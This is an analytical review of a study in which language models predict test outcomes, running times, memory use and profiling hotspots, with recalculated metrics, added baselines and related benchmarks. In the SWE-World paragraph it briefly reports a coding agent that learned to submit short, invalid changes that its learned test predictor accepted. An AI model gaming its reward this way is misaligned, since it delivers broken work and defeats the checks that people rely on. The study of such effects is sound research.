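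The model doesn't have to search the project. Its prompt contains every function that ran during the test, then other functions from the project until the code reaches 500,000 characters (400,000 in the printed template), and up to 60,000 characters of the test file. A programmer could select this code only by running the test first, so the researchers regard the set-up as the best case for supplying context. The model has to return ten fields at once:

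- an explanation of two to four sentences
- the outcome: passed, failed or error
- the line where the test fails, and the type of exception
- the peak memory in bytes, and the running time in milliseconds
- four ranked lists: the functions and the lines that take the most time, and those that allocate the most memory

The study reports no scores for the failing line or the exception type.

### Which tests will fail

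For the outcome, the study treats a failing test as the thing to detect. Precision is the share of the model's predicted failures that really fail, and recall is the share of real failures that it predicts. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The study doesn't give the number of failing cases, but its figures fit exactly 200 failures and 235 passes. GPT-5.5, for example, must have predicted 149 failures, of which 147 were real. Its precision is 147/149, or 0.987, its recall is 147/200, or 0.735, and its F1 is 0.842. The counts and accuracies in this table follow from the published precision and recall in the same way:

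| Model | Failures caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 235 | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 147 | 2 | 0.842 | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99 | 29 | 0.604 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 8 | 0.545 | 70% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79 | 39 | 0.497 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 15 | 0.486 | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64 | 20 | 0.451 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 21 | 0.393 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 2 | 0.378 | 64% |
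| Code World Model | 42 | 24 | 0.316 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 25 | 0.282 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 4 | 0.145 | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 | 1 | 0.049 | 55% |
| Always "failed" | 200 | 235 | 0.630 | 46% |
| Always "passed" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54% |

The last two rows are baselines missing from the study, each giving the same answer for every test. Always answering "failed" would give an F1 of 0.63, higher than every model except GPT-5.5. This mostly reflects how F1 is calculated. It gives no credit for correctly predicting that a test will pass, so models that are cautious about predicting failure score much lower. On plain accuracy, all twelve models beat both baselines, though the weakest do so only narrowly.

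Most models' main weakness is that they predict too often that tests will pass. Bogomolov and Zharov attribute this to reliance on the natural language in code, citing the *CodeCrash* results. A simpler explanation is that most tests in a working project pass, and the prompt doesn't mention that almost half of the tests in this set fail. GPT-5.4 predicted failure for 47 of the 200 failing tests and only 2 of the 235 passing ones. A model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would flag about the same share of each, so GPT-5.4 evidently can distinguish many of them, but it predicts failure only when it is almost certain.

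An easy check would be to tell the models how many tests fail. A better one would use the before-and-after design to compare the probability a model gives to "failed" for the same test on the broken and the fixed code, so that a general expectation of success cancels out. The data would also suit probes, which the researchers leave to future work. Five of the models have public weights, and a probe that distinguishes the broken code from the fixed code on the same test can't be relying on the project or the difficulty of the problem, as probes on coding agents could.

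GPT-5.5 may also have learned some of the bugs and their fixes in training, since they were public well before December 2025, the model's knowledge cutoff according to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.5*. Testing the model on newly introduced bugs in the same projects would show how much of the 0.842 depends on that knowledge.

### Reading the time estimates

Running times differ by factors of thousands, so the study compares them on a logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 is a factor of 10. For each model, it fits a straight line to all the cases:

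$$\log_{10}(\text{predicted}) = a \log_{10}(\text{actual}) + b$$

Perfect predictions would give a slope $a$ of 1 and an intercept $b$ of 0. For GPT-5.4, which had the smallest average error, the slope is 0.800 and the intercept 0.500. A test that takes 1 millisecond has a logarithm of 0, so the line gives $10^{0.5}$, or 3.2 milliseconds. A test that takes 10 seconds, or 10,000 milliseconds, has a logarithm of 4, and the line gives $10^{0.8 \times 4 + 0.5}$, or about 5,000 milliseconds. GPT-5.4 therefore tends to triple the fast test and halve the slow one. Here are the same conversions for some of the other models:

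| Model | Slope | Intercept | Average error | Estimate for 1 ms | Estimate for 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 3.2 ms | 5.0 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.895 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 4.5 ms | 17 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.630 | 0.917 | 0.944 | 8.3 ms | 2.7 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.779 | 1.221 | 1.182 | 17 ms | 22 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.848 | 1.382 | 1.350 | 24 ms | 59 s |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.305 | 1.328 | 1.295 | 21 ms | 0.35 s |

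The average error is the mean absolute difference between the two logarithms. GPT-5.4's 0.578 is equivalent to an error of a factor of 3.8, and Sonnet's 1.350 to a factor of 22. The intercept, by contrast, is the line's error at 1 millisecond only. For GPT-5.4, the line's error shrinks to zero at about 316 milliseconds and then turns negative. Individual predictions also scatter around the line, which adds to the average error but not to the intercept.

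Every model has a slope below 1, meaning that its estimates are pulled towards the average. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would do the same, although Bogomolov and Zharov count it as a fault. If the source code determines only 80% of the variation in the logarithm of running time, the best possible estimates have a slope of 0.8, because guessing closer to the average reduces the error when the forecaster is unsure. Qwen3-30B's slope of 0.305 is a fault, however, because its estimates barely follow the real times. The researchers note that it often answered "12345 ms".

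### Memory, and an intercept at one byte

The difference between intercept and error matters more for memory than for time. The study concludes from the positive intercepts that the models overestimate both, mostly by at least a factor of 10. But memory is measured in bytes, so the intercept is the fitted line's error for a test that needs a single byte, and every test in the data needs more than 10 kilobytes.

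The published figures are enough to work out what happens in the range that matters. A fitted line always passes through the average of the data, and a model's average error can't be smaller than the line's error at that point. If all twelve models answered the same cases, these two constraints together put the average test (on the logarithmic scale) at about 70 to 150 kilobytes. For a test that needs 100 kilobytes, the fitted lines give:

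| Model | Intercept | Average error | Estimate for 100 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.176 | 0.567 | 73 KB |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.883 | 0.631 | 154 KB |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.844 | 0.723 | 25 KB |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.616 | 0.729 | 423 KB |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.097 | 0.833 | 459 KB |
| Code World Model | 3.761 | 1.004 | 49 KB |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.063 | 1.188 | 1,220 KB |

Three of the twelve models underestimate the memory of a typical test, and only GPT-5 Mini overestimates it about tenfold. The claim of overestimation is better supported for time. By the same calculation, the average test takes between 2 and 36 milliseconds. For a 10-millisecond test, the three Claude models overestimate the time by a factor of 10 to 20, and every other model except Code World Model overestimates it by a factor of 2 to 6.

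### What the prompt leaves out

The prompt doesn't specify the machine. A processor that is twice as fast halves the running time of most tests, a difference of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. GPT-5.4's error for a 10-millisecond test is the same size, so its prediction may simply fit a slower computer. But an unknown machine can't explain Sonnet's factor of 17. It can't explain low slopes either, because a uniformly faster machine shifts all the times by the same amount on that scale. Memory use depends less on the processor, but it does depend on the versions of Python and the libraries.

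Differing definitions of running time may also contribute. In the prompt, running time includes the test's set-up and clean-up code, while the paper describes timing the test function from start to finish. If the tracer left out the set-up, a correct answer to the prompt would be higher than the measured time. In Django, where the set-up can involve a database, the difference could be large.

A constant guess would again be a useful comparison. If the logarithms of the running times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, always guessing the middle value gives an average error of 0.80, which is lower than that of ten of the twelve models. The true spread may be larger or smaller, and anyone with the released data could calculate it. The memory results also suggest that a model can do well on this measure by keeping its guesses near the middle, since Qwen3-30B, with a slope of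 only 0.312, has a slightly smaller average error than GPT-5.5, with a slope of 0.802.

The study has no human baseline either, and programmers might not do well. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that users of shared computers estimate their jobs' running times inaccurately. When Sonnet 4.6 supervised experiments for Bogomolov and Zharov, it always predicted that a run would take about 20 minutes, whether it took 7 minutes or 2 hours.

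### Finding the costliest function

A profiler is a tool that measures which parts of a program use the most time or memory. The study scores the models' ranked lists in two ways. Recall@5 is the share of cases in which the costliest item is among the model's first five. NDCG@5 also takes the order and the size of each cost into account. It adds up the measured costs $r_i$ of the five items, giving less weight to lower places,

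$$\text{DCG@5} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and divides the result by the score of the best possible list.

Suppose a test spends 60 milliseconds in function A, 30 in B and 10 in C. The best list scores 60 + 30/1.58 + 10/2, or 83.9. If a model lists B first, A third and C fifth, with functions that never ran in second and fourth place, it scores 30 + 0 + 60/2 + 0 + 10/2.58, or 63.9. Its NDCG@5 is 63.9/83.9, or 0.76, and its recall@5 for this case is 1, because A is on the list.

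No model came close to this. These are the best results in each category:

| What the model ranks | Best recall@5 | Best NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions by time | 0.168 (GPT-5.5) | 0.197 (GPT-5.4) |
| Functions by memory | 0.145 (GPT-5 Mini) | 0.127 (GPT-5.5) |
| Lines by time | 0.106 (GPT-5.5) | 0.111 (GPT-5.5) |
| Lines by memory | 0.094 (GPT-5.5) | 0.095 (GPT-5.5) |

Most of the functions and lines the models listed had not run. Even for functions ranked by time, at most 33% of a model's entries had run. Putting each model's entries in the right order would have multiplied NDCG@5 by about 1.5 for functions and 2 for lines, so ordering errors lowered the scores, but choosing the wrong items lowered them more.

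The result for functions is the study's best evidence of a weakness in following execution, because it doesn't depend on the machine's speed and the prompt included every function that ran. It is still hard to judge without a baseline. If a test runs 100 functions, five random picks will include the most resource-intensive one 5% of the time. Programmers often guess wrong too, which is why they use profilers. Some correct answers may also have scored zero, because a function's name had to match the recorded name in full.

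The results for lines are much weaker evidence. The model had to give line numbers, but the template shows none in the source code. The model also couldn't rely on counting lines, because the prompt can leave out parts of a file. Unless the actual prompts contained line numbers, remembering the file would often be the only way to answer correctly.

### Why Code World Model did badly

Despite its training on execution traces, Code World Model came last or nearly last on most of the resource and profiling measures. It did worse on them than Qwen3-30B, a general model of similar size. Bogomolov and Zharov found this surprising, and they conclude that the model's ability to predict program states doesn't transfer to wider knowledge of software.

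The model's low score on running time mostly reflects missing answers. In 247 cases, it answered 0 milliseconds and said it couldn't calculate the time precisely. The researchers replaced each zero with 0.01 milliseconds so they could take logarithms, which produces an error of 3 for a test that takes 10 milliseconds. If 10 milliseconds was a typical running time, the zeros alone account for about 1.7 of the model's average error of 1.816.

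Code World Model's training also gave it little basis for predicting running time or memory, since the traces contain no milliseconds or bytes. Test outcomes are closer to what it was trained on. It correctly predicted 42 failures, with 24 false alarms, while Qwen3-30B correctly predicted 5, with 1 false alarm. Trace training may have helped, but this comparison can't establish that because the two models differ in many ways.

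### What more reasoning would change

The study doesn't report how much the models reasoned before answering. This matters because a test can call dozens of functions, too many to trace in an explanation of two to four sentences. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 don't reason by default, while the page on GPT-5.5 lists medium reasoning effort as the default. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, written for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, says reasoning is off unless the developer turns it on.

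GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each raised two false alarms, but GPT-5.5 caught three times as many failures. If Bogomolov and Zharov used the default settings, this lead may come largely from reasoning. GPT-5.4 had smaller average errors when predicting running time and memory, which makes sense if a model can trace a test by reasoning but can't work out the machine's speed that way.

Other studies show that written reasoning helps models predict test results. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained models to stand in for the real test environment when training coding agents. One of these models takes an agent's change, the tests and the correct fix, then writes a test report and predicts whether the change passes. With 4,000 training examples, its accuracy was 57.8% without written reasoning and 71.2% with it. Judging by the published scores, about 55% of the changes passed, so always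 predicting a pass would have been almost as accurate as the version without reasoning.

With the full training data, the largest version reached 77.0% accuracy and an F1 of 0.794. Always answering "passes" would give an F1 of about 0.71. GLM-4.7, a general model without this training, did about as well, at 76.8% and 0.798. The predictions are still useful. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 55.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after training without any real test runs, and 68.2% when the predictor chose among eight attempts. But when Sun and colleagues used the predictor, without reasoning, as the training reward, the agent learned to submit short, invalid changes that the predictor accepted.

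Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, let a model explore the repository for up to 100 steps. It could run small Python scripts of its own but not the project's code. The task was to decide whether two changes would give the same test results. One pair was meant to fix how Django prints years with two digits:

```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
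```

For the year 476, both versions seem to give 76, but the first crashes because the Django file defines its own `format` function, which takes a date, not a number. With an ordinary prompt, the model treated `format` as Python's built-in function. When a template required it to trace every test and give evidence for each claim, it searched for the definition and found the problem.

On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, with almost three times as many steps. The scores fit 100 equivalent pairs and 70 different ones, so always answering "equivalent" would score 59%. In a second test, the model compared 200 changes written by an agent with the correct fix, and half of the changes were wrong:

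| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the text, with the best cut-off | 73% |
| One answer, from the problem and the two changes | 86.0% |
| Exploring the repository, ordinary prompt | 87.0% |
| Exploring the repository, with the template | 93.0% |

These results aren't directly comparable with Bogomolov and Zharov's, because a model that sees the correct fix has a much easier task, and comparing the text alone gives 73%. The gain from the template is more relevant, since the model and its information stay the same. A low score from a model that answers in a few sentences is therefore weak evidence of what it could predict with more work. Some of the remaining errors come from missing knowledge, as when the model guessed what an outside library does from its function names.

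### Estimates with the hardware stated

Molakalapalli and colleagues avoid two of the problems with the time estimates. Their benchmark, PreRun, asks how long it takes to train or run an AI model, and the prompt specifies the graphics processor, the batch size, the numerical precision and exactly what is timed. It also includes a constant baseline, the median of the known times. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in Bogomolov and Zharov's study. These are the results for generating text in 16 configurations:

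| Method | Average error | Within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the median | 64.3% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with five measured examples | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, trained on 32 configurations | 5.0% | 100% |

The random forest, a standard statistical method, still did best, but Opus 5.5 was off by only a fifth without having seen any measurements. gpt-oss-120b did worse than the constant and underestimated the times, which it had not done in the tests of Python projects. Molakalapalli and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, which may again explain part of the gap.

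Opus 5.5 was less reliable elsewhere. For one kind of measurement, which adds up only certain parts of the computation, 22% of its estimates were within a factor of 2, but all were when it was given five examples. Without them, the model must have had the relative times roughly right and the overall scale wrong. PreRun describes each job by its settings, not its code, so it tests knowledge of performance more than the ability to understand programs. Its results still suggest that adding a few measured tests to Bogomolov and Zharov's prompt could remove much of the error in the time estimates.

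Small models trained on measurements can also make accurate predictions. In *Omniwise*, Wang and Awad (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict measures such as memory bandwidth from the code of programs for two AMD graphics processors. More than 90% of its predictions were within 10% of the measured values. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025) used a 300-million-parameter model to predict the memory use of solutions to programming problems. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true values was above 0.9, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

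Akhauri and colleagues' result is also relevant to the missing probes. They trained only the part of the model that produces the number and left the part that reads the code as it was after pretraining, so the pretrained hidden states must contain a good deal of information related to memory use. But the trained part is far more powerful than a linear probe and could have learned much of the relationship itself.

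### Effects outside the repository

A change can pass every test in its own repository and still break another program that depends on that code. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters to predict which components of a larger system a change will break. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is instead trained to simulate the responses an agent gets from terminals, websites and other environments, and those responses may never show the broken component.

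The training data came from applying several alternative changes to the same state of a system and running everything affected. The baseline, a form of static analysis, marks every component that a recorded chain of dependencies connects to the change. On 90 cases from artificial systems that the model hadn't seen, the trained model had an F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for the baseline. The model was better at predicting breaks caused by unrecorded connections, such as undeclared shared data, but the baseline was better where the dependencies were recorded.

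Those hidden breaks were much harder to predict in real libraries. Showing the model the code where each component uses the changed function only raised its F1 on them from 0.142 to 0.198.

Su and colleagues also sample the model's prediction several times to get a probability for each component, which is more useful than a yes or no. If leaving a component broken is five times as bad as updating it in advance, updating is worthwhile whenever the probability of a break exceeds 1/5. Similarly, the cautious models in Bogomolov and Zharov's study miss most failures because they predict failure only when they are almost certain, but their probabilities might still be good enough to decide which tests to run first.
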